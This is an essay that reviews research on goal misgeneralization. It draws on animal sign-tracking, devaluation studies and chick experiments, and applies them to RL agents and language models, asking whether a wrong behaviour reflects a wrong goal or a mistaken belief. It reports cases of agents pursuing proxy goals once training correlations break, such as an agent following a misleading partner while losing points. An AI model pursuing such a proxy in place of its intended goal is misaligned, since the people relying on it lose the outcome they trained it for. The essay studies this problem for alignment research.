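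*Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) describes a 1974 experiment in which a light came on at one end of a chamber just before food arrived at the other. Pigeons pecked at the light even though doing so made them miss the chance to get the food. Rodents, too, can keep going to a lever when touching it cancels the food. If these animals were approaching the cue as a means to food, the approach reliably failed.

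### Making the food unpleasant

Experimenters can test whether an animal is doing something for the sake of food by making it stop wanting the food, a method called *outcome devaluation*. They let the animal eat the food and then make it ill, usually with an injection of lithium chloride, so that it develops an aversion to the food. The cue is absent throughout. They then present the cue again without food, so the animal cannot learn anything new about what the food is like. If it was responding to the cue for the sake of the food, it should respond less from the start.

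Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, tried this with 48 rats, using sugar water as the reward. After 7 or 15 training sessions of 25 trials each, half the rats drank sugar water in their home cages and got the injection immediately afterwards. The other half got the drink and the injection a day apart, so that they would not connect the two. The researchers then ran 20 test trials with the lever but no sugar water, and analysed the first ten.

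The rats with the aversion pressed the lever more than they had in training. They also tended to visit the cup less, although this change was not quite statistically significant. When Morrison and colleagues divided the rats at the median score, nearly all the change came from the half that had favoured the cup. The other half did not press the lever significantly more or less often. The score in training accounted for 40% of the variation in how much the score later changed among the rats with the aversion, but less than 0.1% among the controls.

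*Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* (2020) similarly reports that devaluing sugar pellets reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats. Sign-trackers seem to want the lever whether or not they want the reward it predicts.

This reading calls for caution. The median score in Morrison and colleagues' experiment was −0.466, so many of the rats they classed as sign-trackers still went to the cup more than to the lever. Those rats also kept visiting the cup after the aversion, as if it had become attractive in the same way as the lever, so they may not have gone there for the food. Morrison and colleagues therefore warn that whether an animal goes to the sign or to the site of the food does not reveal what controls its behaviour.

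A second problem is that the findings conflict. Derman and colleagues reported in 2018 that devaluation reduces sign-tracking. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, cite that study as a challenge to the view that sign-trackers are less sensitive to devaluation than goal-trackers.

Amaya and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the disagreement. They trained 20 rats to press a lever for food pellets, then used illness to make them averse to the pellets, half in the test chamber and half in plastic cages elsewhere. Both groups came to refuse almost all the pellets. Back in the chamber, the rats that had become ill there pressed the lever about 17 fewer times a minute than before, while the other group's rate fell by only about one press a minute. When the pellets returned, the rats that had become ill elsewhere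 also ate more of them. These rats had learned to dislike the food in the cages but had not fully carried that dislike over to the chamber. In a separate experiment, illness in the chamber without any food did not reduce lever pressing as much, so a general fear of the chamber doesn't explain the result.

This matters for Morrison and colleagues' result, because they created and tested the aversion in the home cage. Their rats had developed an aversion to sugar water there, but may still have wanted it in the chamber. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* (2023) supports this explanation, reporting that four or five pairings of food and illness inside the chamber sharply reduced both kinds of behaviour, unlike some of its authors' earlier experiments. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (Keefer,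 Bacharach and colleagues, 2020) found that the result also varies with the amount of training and the method of devaluation.

A real difference between sign-tracking and goal-tracking probably remains, since several groups have found that weak forms of devaluation, such as making the rats ill in another place or letting them eat their fill, reduce goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. But the difference may have more to do with the rats than with the lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), the researchers devalued the food before the rats had ever seen the lever. A light had signalled food, and the rats that later became sign-trackers kept going to the food cup when the light came on, even though the food had made them ill. They had learned both facts as well as the other rats had. They seem to have been worse at combining them,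 which is different from wanting a lever for its own sake.

### Value that the cue has stored up

Cinotti and colleagues use a model that shows how a cue could keep attracting a rat after the reward has lost its value. The simulated rat has two learning systems. One learns what leads to what, and works out the best action from what it currently knows about the consequences. The other stores one number for each feature of the chamber, such as the lever or the cup. A weighting determines how much each system influences the rat's choices, and a rat that relies mostly on the stored numbers tends to become a sign-tracker.

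The stored value *V* of the lever changes after each experience according to two equations:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(lever)

*V*(lever) ← *V*(lever) + αδ

Here *r* is any immediate reward, *V*(next) is the value of the best feature available next, γ discounts what comes later, and α sets the speed of learning. The *prediction error*, δ, is the difference between what happened and what the rat expected. Cinotti and colleagues set γ to 0.8 and α to 0.03. In the simplest case, food worth 1 comes straight after the lever, and the lever's value settles at 0.8, where δ is zero.

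Now suppose the food makes the rat ill in a place without the lever. The system that works out consequences can take the illness into account immediately. The lever's stored value stays at 0.8 because the rat has not met the lever since. In a test with no food, that value falls by only 3% on each trial, so it is still about 0.59 after ten trials. A rat that relies on the stored value would keep approaching the lever throughout the part of the test that Morrison and colleagues analysed.

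For such a rat, the lever is neither a means nor an end in the ordinary sense. The rat doesn't approach it as a means, because what the lever leads to no longer makes any difference. But we would normally expect someone who wants a thing for its own sake to keep wanting it after learning that it leads to nothing. The lever has its value only because food once followed it, and would slowly lose that value if food never followed it again.

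Heck and colleagues say that the cue becomes desirable "in itself" for sign-trackers, but they distinguish this kind of wanting from desires, which an individual can pursue or hold back depending on the circumstances. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could easily come to want a correlated feature in the same way, since many training methods use the same kind of equation. Its behaviour would show that the feature attracts it in its own right, but most people mean more than that by a goal.

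### Running away from food to reach it

An experiment with chicks casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that approaching something is at least an attempt to reach it. In *An Approach through the Looking-Glass* (1986), Wayne Hershberger taught chicks to eat from a distinctive bowl and then put them in a straight runway with the bowl some way off. Whenever a chick moved, the bowl moved in the same direction at twice the speed. A chick therefore had to back away from the bowl to reach it, because running towards it drove it farther off.

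The task takes little effort. If the bowl is a distance *D* in front of the chick, the chick only has to back away by *D*, because the bowl travels 2*D* in that time and catches up with it. The chick would also have to walk *D* to reach an ordinary bowl at that distance. But the chicks kept chasing the food and did not learn to back away from it.

The looking-glass runway suggests that the sight of a food bowl makes a chick run towards it, whether or not the chick knows that running will get it the food. In the ordinary world this is enough to get the chick fed, so anyone watching would say that it wants the food and knows how to reach it. The runway result counts against the claim about what the chick knows, not the claim that it wants the food. This isn't quite certain, because a chick might learn that running drives the bowl away and be unable to stop itself, as people sometimes are. Even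 then, its knowledge would not be controlling what it did.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this kind of evidence into two criteria in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They argue that explaining an action by a belief and a desire requires evidence of both. The *belief criterion* requires the action to depend on its effects, so if the experimenter changes those effects, the animal should adjust its behaviour. The *desire criterion* requires the action to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, which is what devaluation tests. Seeing an animal approach its food is evidence for neither, because an animal that the sight of food automatically attracts would approach in the same way. A rat that presses a lever to obtain food is a better candidate, because an experimenter can change both what pressing does and how much the rat wants the food.

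Sign-tracking shows why both criteria are necessary. Amaya and colleagues' rats pressed the lever less once they disliked the food in the chamber, so their behaviour depended on how much they wanted it. But pressing had never produced food, and other rodents keep going to the lever even when touching it takes food away. The rat seems to approach because it expects food, but not in order to get it. So an action can depend on the value of an outcome without being aimed at that outcome.

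The belief criterion is difficult to apply to many trained agents. If we hung the robot's lamp on a motorised rail that copies Hershberger's runway, the robot would probably chase it forever. But a network with fixed parameters and no memory cannot learn the new rule, whereas the chicks at least had the opportunity, so the failure would be weak evidence about whether the robot had been trying to reach the lamp. A fair test would need an agent that had encountered different rules in training, or one that can learn a new rule during the test.

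GPT-OSS-20B can do this, because an experimenter can state the rule in its instructions. After checking that the model understands, the experimenter could tell it that it already holds a key, or that picking one up will block the way to the goal. A model that wants to have a key should stop heading for the one on the grid when it already has one. If it kept heading for the letter on the grid in both cases, the letter would be attracting it much as the bowl attracted the chicks.

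## A different goal or a mistaken belief

An agent's actions depend on both its goals and its beliefs, so an observer can explain the same action in more than one way. A robot that walks to the lamp may want to be under the lamp, or it may want the charger and believe that the charger is under the lamp. If it keeps going there after the charger has moved, it may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and an outdated belief about where the charger is.

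### Situations that separate the two

Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the probability that the charger is at the lamp's end of the corridor. A robot that wants the charger should walk to the lamp whenever *p* is above one half, while a robot that wants the lamp should walk there whatever *p* is. During training *p* is close to 1, so the two behave alike. To tell them apart, we have to push *p* below one half without moving the lamp.

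The most direct way to tell a different goal from a mistaken belief is to make the charger easy to detect, by giving the robot the better sensor or placing the charger beside its starting point. This works only if the robot can recognise a charger, and the CoinRun agent may not have been able to recognise coins.

We could also let the robot discover during the test that the correlation no longer holds. Suppose the robot remembers earlier trials, and we run many in a row with the charger always at the opposite end from the lamp. (If we placed the charger at random, going to the lamp first would be as good on average as any other choice, so the test would reveal little.) The robot starts out nearly certain that the two are together in 99% of trials, and gives odds of only one in a million to the opposite rule, that they are apart in 99% of trials. Each trial in which they are apart multiplies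 those odds by 99. After three trials the odds are 0.97 to 1, so the robot should still try the lamp first, but after four they are 96 to 1 and it should go the other way. Even with starting odds of one in 10²⁰, it should change direction after eleven trials. A robot that still goes to the lamp after a hundred trials either isn't pursuing the charger or isn't learning from the trials.

### The partner that led the wrong way

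Shah and colleagues report an experiment of this kind with an agent that Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, had trained to learn from others. In a simulated three-dimensional landscape, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that was chosen at random and hidden from it. It gained 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and lost 1 point for entering an incorrect one. Because the first sphere always counted as correct and the agent could go round in either direction, a randomly chosen order of five spheres is right one time in twelve.

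In training, the agent often had an expert partner, a scripted bot that knew the order. The bot disappeared and reappeared at random, so remembering the route helped the agent earn reward. The agent received no reward specifically for following the bot, but training included an *auxiliary loss*, an extra error signal that trained the network to predict the bot's position. The network also received its past reward as an input and had a memory that lasted through the episode. The trained agent followed its partner and kept repeating the route after the partner had gone. In 1,000 trials, every cycle it completed went in the direction the partner had shown.

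Shah and colleagues then gave the agent partners that never disappeared, with 100 runs for each type. One type, an anti-expert, always went to an incorrect next sphere. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, losing points, and scored far below a random policy, but it still got past the obstacles skilfully. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They class this as a loss of competence, not as the pursuit of a wrong goal.

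Each further sphere on the anti-expert's route lost the agent a point, so it would have done better to stand still or to choose another sphere at random. After a mistake, the game treats the sphere just entered as a new starting point, so two of the other four spheres count as correct, and a random choice among them would have broken even on average.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the agent had the goal of imitating its partner. But it may have wanted the points and believed that the partner knew the order. Or it may have had that belief and been unable to revise it.

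Bhoopchand and colleagues show individual episodes that help to choose between these explanations. In one, the bot led the agent along a wrong route for half the episode and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route alone. The agent would have had a reason to do this if it believed the route was correct, but not if it only wanted to stay with its partner. A desire could still explain the episode, but it would have to be a desire to reproduce whatever route the agent has seen.

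In another episode, the bot led correctly for 900 steps and then incorrectly, and the agent followed it into the mistakes. By then the agent had followed the correct route, and it could remember such routes in other tests. Losing points was also evidence that something was wrong. An agent that wanted points and weighed this evidence sensibly should have gone back to the earlier route. So either the agent wanted to copy the bot's route, or it had a belief that it could not revise.

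Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a neuron that fired while the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. This is only weak evidence that the agent tracked visits rather than points, because other neurons may have responded to the reward.

### What a network with fixed parameters can learn

Neither test changed the network's parameters, so the agent could revise a belief only through its memory, and training had already determined how its memory would respond to evidence. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents with memory, trained on many related tasks, with ideal agents that start with the right probabilities for those tasks and update them correctly. On prediction tasks and on repeated choices between uncertain payoffs, the trained agents behaved like the ideal ones and had a similar computational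 structure. In effect, a trained agent stores its initial expectations in its parameters and its later conclusions in its memory.

Even an ideal agent of this kind is ideal only for the tasks it was trained on. The partner was nearly perfect in training, so a lost point would usually have meant that the agent had strayed from the partner's route and should follow more closely. In the test, the same response would keep the agent following the anti-expert, and each lost point would lead it to follow more closely. Such agents are also no more cautious in unfamiliar situations, where, according to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), they act as if the uncertainty were known.

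This is why an inability to revise a belief is so hard to rule out. In the lamp example, a robot that assigned even a tiny probability to the opposite rule would eventually change direction. A robot that assigned it zero probability never would, so running more trials could not distinguish it from a robot that wanted the lamp.

This type of network can learn to experiment, though. Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained an agent on an easier version, with four spheres in a small, flat world. It learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order on its own by trying spheres and noticing the results. The agent that met the anti-expert never reached this last stage, because its training tasks became harder as it improved, and it could not solve the task without a partner. Pairing the anti-expert with an agent that already knows how to experiment would be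 more informative. If that agent kept following and losing points, the case for a desire to follow would be much stronger.

Recent work is mixed on how far learning within an episode extends. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a long memory that adapted to families of tasks absent from its training, with success rates up to about 40% above those of competing methods. But in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained by the usual method failed to follow the reward signal when it began to favour walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, none of which their training had encouraged. Agents that inferred the task from rewards in a different way kept improving on the same objectives. The agents that failed had no partner to copy, so an agent can ignore a reward it observes without wanting to follow anybody. The lost points are therefore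 weaker evidence of a desire to imitate.

### Improving the agent's picture of the world

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a claim that suggests another test. It considers an agent that plans with a learned *transition model*, which predicts what state will follow each action, and a learned *reward model*, which predicts how much reward each state brings. A better transition model should help if the agent fails because it predicts the results of its actions badly, but could make matters worse if the reward model favours the wrong outcomes, because the agent would pursue those outcomes more competently.

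The agent PlaNet, for example, works roughly by estimating the current state from its observations, generating many possible action sequences, predicting where each would lead, and using the reward model to add up the expected reward along the way.

Imagine two robots built on this plan. The first has a reward model that gives high reward for being at a charger, and its estimate of the current state places the unseen charger under the lamp. The second has a reward model that gives high reward for being under a lamp. They behave identically in training. The test works for these two robots because, if we correct each robot's belief about the charger's position, the first will go to the charger and the second will still go to the lamp.

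However, the reward model also makes predictions. The second robot's reward model favours lamps because reward always came under a lamp in training, and one could describe this as a false belief that lamps bring reward. The case for calling it a goal is better than it was for the critic in CoinRun, because the robot goes wherever its reward model predicts the most reward. But if the reward model kept learning from the rewards the robot receives, its preference for lamps would fade, as we would expect of a mistaken belief. The test shows which component contains the error, but we can classify the error as one of belief or desire only if we assume that the components correspond to those two things. Many agents, including the one in CoinRun, choose actions with a single network that has no separate transition model to improve.

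Correcting an agent's beliefs can also change what it pursues. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate which of them they can reach. It argues that correcting false estimates reduces both incompetence and the pursuit of wrong targets, because an agent that no longer overestimates its chances of reaching a bad target is less likely to favour it. The apparent wrong goal would then be partly a mistaken belief about what the agent could reach.

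Another approach is to try to read the agent's beliefs without changing them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's picture of a maze from the network's internal activity. Depending on the size of the maze, between 42% and 74% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the failures to the model's imprecise picture of the maze rather than to a failure to pursue the goal.

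This is a promising way to separate belief from desire, but the results are imprecise. The classifier identified only about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one (97.3% against 90.1% for the smallest mazes), which would be strange if the reconstruction accurately recorded the model's beliefs. The researchers suggest that the reconstruction loses detail because it assigns the agent and the goal to single squares, while the network represents them less precisely.

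### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it pursues it. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but their proof applies to any policy. They treat an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where the reward function *R* represents what the agent wants and the planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. An observer who knows the agent's policy π knows only that *p*(*R*) = π.

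The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so further experiments on its behaviour would not help.

For the robot, one pair is a sensible planner and a desire for the lamp. Another is a planner that always expects the charger to be under the lamp and a desire for the charger. If the robot walks past a charger in plain view, we can keep the desire for the charger by choosing a planner that also disbelieves the robot's sensors. It may be true that the sphere-visiting agent could not revise its belief, but this explanation has the same form, and the theorem guarantees that some explanation of this form is always available.

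The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any pair that yields the policy must contain enough information to specify it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
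- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

We can also take any sensible pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and reverse both. A robot that aims to charge and plans well has the same policy as one that aims to avoid charging and always chooses the worst way to do so. Turning one description into the other takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity hardly favours either.

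Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. This may be less true of a robot in a corridor, whose goal and mistakes could be described in a sentence, although the reversed pair would remain as an alternative. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. It is a separate question whether any fact makes these assumptions correct.

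### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the observer much more information. They assume that the agent maximizes its expected utility and that the observer can measure that utility. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. But the observer doesn't know the causal model from which the agent derives those beliefs.

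Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. In training, 40% of patients are at level 1. Some patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. They construct two causal models that agree about everything in training but disagree about the patients taking this drug. In one model, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of these patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. Training included patients who were naturally at level 1 but none whom the drug had put there, so the AI could have learned either model, and we cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

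Let Δ be the success rate that the AI expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0, once the drug has fixed patients' blood pressure. The lowest value consistent with the training data is

min Δ = *P*₁(level 1 and success) + *P*₀(level 1 and failure) − 1,

where *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the frequencies in training under treatments 1 and 0. Here this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation with the treatments exchanged gives a highest value of 0.8, so the AI might prefer either one. We could rule out treatment 0 only if the lowest value were above zero. Neither frequency in the formula can exceed the share of patients at level 1, so more than half the patients in training would have to be at that level.

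In the corridor, the corresponding condition is that the lamp and the charger are at opposite ends, which never happened in training. As the frequency of a condition falls towards zero, the lowest possible Δ falls to −1 and the highest rises to 1, so the training data rule out no value of Δ. Even if we knew that the robot wanted the charger and had learned its training environment perfectly, we could not tell from its behaviour in training which way it would walk if they were at opposite ends.

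*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge "proxy-distinguishing". It proves that when such situations are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still earn nearly the highest possible average reward. Their rarity also makes the wrong goal hard to detect by watching the policy during training.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has acquired its own idea of health in place of the one its designers measure. If we assume nothing about how the two are related, the AI's behaviour in training again rules out no value of Δ. But if the AI's idea agrees at least 90% of the time when the designers' measure indicates health, Δ must lie between −0.64 and 0.82. This range is wider than the previous one, but it still excludes some values. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow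 it further.

### Assumptions that would support a verdict

The most useful assumption is that an agent brings the same beliefs to different tasks. Suppose we also train the robot to deliver parcels to the charger. If it takes a parcel straight to a charger far from the lamp, it evidently knows where the charger is. If it then walks to the lamp when its battery runs low, a mistaken belief could explain this only if the belief disappeared whenever the robot was carrying a parcel. A desire to be under the lamp would be a much better explanation. We would still have to check that the robot had not learned a separate habit for each task.

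It would also help to assume that a widely competent agent has an accurate picture of its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this by proving that any agent able to generalize to a wide enough range of tasks must encode a model of the world in its policy. The more an agent can do, the harder it is to blame its failures on ignorance. But the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this model, so an agent might encode the charger's position without using it to choose where to walk.

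To rule out the possibility that the agent cannot revise its beliefs, we need evidence that it can learn from the kind of event that should have changed them. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy. This would probably fix the problem, but like the 2% of randomized levels in CoinRun, it would produce a different agent, and we would learn little about the original. It would be more informative to find a task in which the original agent already changes its behaviour after losing points.

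Without such evidence, the most plausible account of the sphere-visiting agent is that it learned to treat its partner's route as correct and never learned to doubt it. It had no experience of a bad partner, could not find the order by itself, and kept to the wrong route after its partner was gone. A desire to imitate would explain the same behaviour, but we would have better reason to infer one if the agent kept imitating after showing that it knew a more rewarding route and could choose it while its partner was there.

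## Intentional-stance accounts

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal predicts its behaviour well. An observer who cannot separate what an agent wants from what it believes can still compare how well different descriptions of the agent predict its behaviour. Both of the main definitions of goal misgeneralization draw on Dennett's idea.

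### Treating a system as a rational agent

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

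Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs. The stance works for people, fish and chess computers. It also works to some extent for thermostats and for lightning, which an electrician once described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to ground.

Saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour well, but no better than saying that it turns the boiler off at 20 degrees. Good predictions are therefore not quite enough, and an account of goals needs a second condition, that the goal predicts the behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute this condition to Dennett too, as the idea that the intentional stance is much more productive than the physical stance for some systems.

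Dennett also gives rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute. By default, the interpreter assumes that an agent believes all the relevant truths its experience has made available and wants what it ought to want. False beliefs and bizarre desires need special explanations, and the explanation of a false belief normally starts from true ones.

When the robot walks to a lamp with no charger under it, these rules favour attributing a mistaken belief to it. The robot ought to want to charge, and it would expect to find the charger there because that is where the charger always was in training. But if the robot walks past a charger in plain view, the rules favour attributing a desire for the lamp, because, as Dennett points out, we are very reluctant to accept that someone is ignorant of what is in front of them.

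### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate which stance better fits a system. It describes the system either as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which optimizes some function, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a record of what the system did in one run. The two descriptions give it these probabilities:

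*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over devices *d*

Here η is the observer's prior probability for each reward function or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The observer can then infer the most likely goal, since the probability of *R* given τ is proportional to *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).

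Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. They did not train a network, but wrote trajectories by hand to imitate four kinds of policy. In the two middle columns, lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the trajectory imitates | −log *p*(τ \| agent) | −log *p*(τ \| device) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: takes the shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
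| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the usual square although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

With natural logarithms, the gap of 15.9 in the second row means the trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. So the method clearly distinguishes a policy that goes efficiently to the wrong place from one that gets lost.

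However, the result depends on which devices were in the comparison. Each device received only the type of square it was facing, so it could not determine its position on the grid. The agents received their position, and their possible goals included every accessible square. A policy that walks straight to one particular square was therefore bound to look more like an agent than a device.

CoinRun would be a harder test. Describing the agent as a device that presses right and jumps over whatever is in front of it might predict its runs very well. If that description did better than the agent description, the CoinRun agent would not count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues did not do this calculation, so they haven't shown that their best-known example meets their formal definition, though it may well do so. They say that sensible prior probabilities for goals are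 generally hard to choose, and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

The method also doesn't distinguish between an agent's possible reasons for going somewhere. A path to the usual square gets the same score whether the policy seeks that square or expects to find something there.

### Behaviour that is consistent with a goal

Shah and colleagues also cite the intentional stance as their inspiration, but their definition is looser. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't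 require the model to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it.

Shah and colleagues keep the first part of Dennett's account and mostly drop the second. They look for a "non-trivial" task that the model performs nearly perfectly, but they do not require the goal to predict the model's behavior better than a simpler description does.

Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked redundant questions like "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before giving an answer. The behaviour fits their definition, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Gopher was copying the pattern of the samples, and attributing the goal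 to Gopher doesn't help us predict anything more.

Their definition also lets several goals fit the same behaviour. In another of their experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its training was consistent with a range of goals, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters were present, and its behaviour in the test fell between those two extremes.

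The two definitions can disagree because only Shah and colleagues' definition requires the model to be capable of the intended task. If the CoinRun agent has no internal representation of coins, as Trinh and colleagues' results suggest, it might need a lot of retraining before it could collect them. Shah and colleagues would then have to call its behaviour a capability failure, but it could still count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition.

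### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Both definitions give a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a measure of how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. Entropy measures randomness.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To measure how strongly its behaviour is directed at the cheese, we first write down a utility function for the goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.

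Next, we need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. We can't assume that it would always succeed, because an incompetent mouse can still want cheese. For every possible level of success, we therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

π(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[*U* | *d′*, *s*]),

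where *s* is what the mouse observes, *d* is the action it takes, E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of that action, and the sum is over all the actions *d′* that it could take. The number β says how reliably the mouse chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Finally, we pick the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare the quality of the prediction with a random guess:

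score = max over β of E[log π(*D* | *S*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of actions available. The average is over what the mouse really observes and does.

For the 80% mouse, the best value of β is log 2, which makes the predicted chance of going to the cheese 80%. The average log probability of its actions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of the bit). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0.

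A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the scores for avoidance negative.

### The scores for the lamp and the charger

Now take a robot that always walks to the lamp, which it can see and which is equally likely to be at either end. The utility is again 1 if the first end the robot walks to has what it is looking for, and 0 otherwise.

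In training, walking to the lamp always takes the robot to the charger too, so each goal predicts its behaviour perfectly once β is large enough. Both goals score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

In testing, the experimenter places the charger independently of the lamp. "Reach the lamp" still scores 0.69. But the robot now has an even chance of finding the charger whichever way it walks, so the two expected utilities in the formula are equal, and the predicted policy is a coin toss for every value of β. "Reach the charger" therefore scores 0. The same calculation gives the scores for other arrangements:

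| Position of the charger | "Reach the lamp" | "Reach the charger" |
|---|---|---|
| Always under the lamp (training) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Under the lamp in 51% of trials | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Independent of the lamp (testing) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always at the opposite end | 0.69 | 0.69, for avoiding it |

In the second row, walking to the lamp is still the best way to find the charger even if the charger is there only slightly more often than not, so with a large enough β, the goal predicts that the robot will walk there every time. The score measures how well the goal predicts this behavior, not how much the robot gains from it.

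The robot does the same thing in every row. The scores depend only on its behaviour and the real environment, so they are the same for a robot that wants to be under the lamp and one that wants the charger and wrongly believes it is under the lamp. The second robot gets a charger score of 0 in testing and, when the charger is always at the opposite end, counts as avoiding the charger even though it is looking for it.

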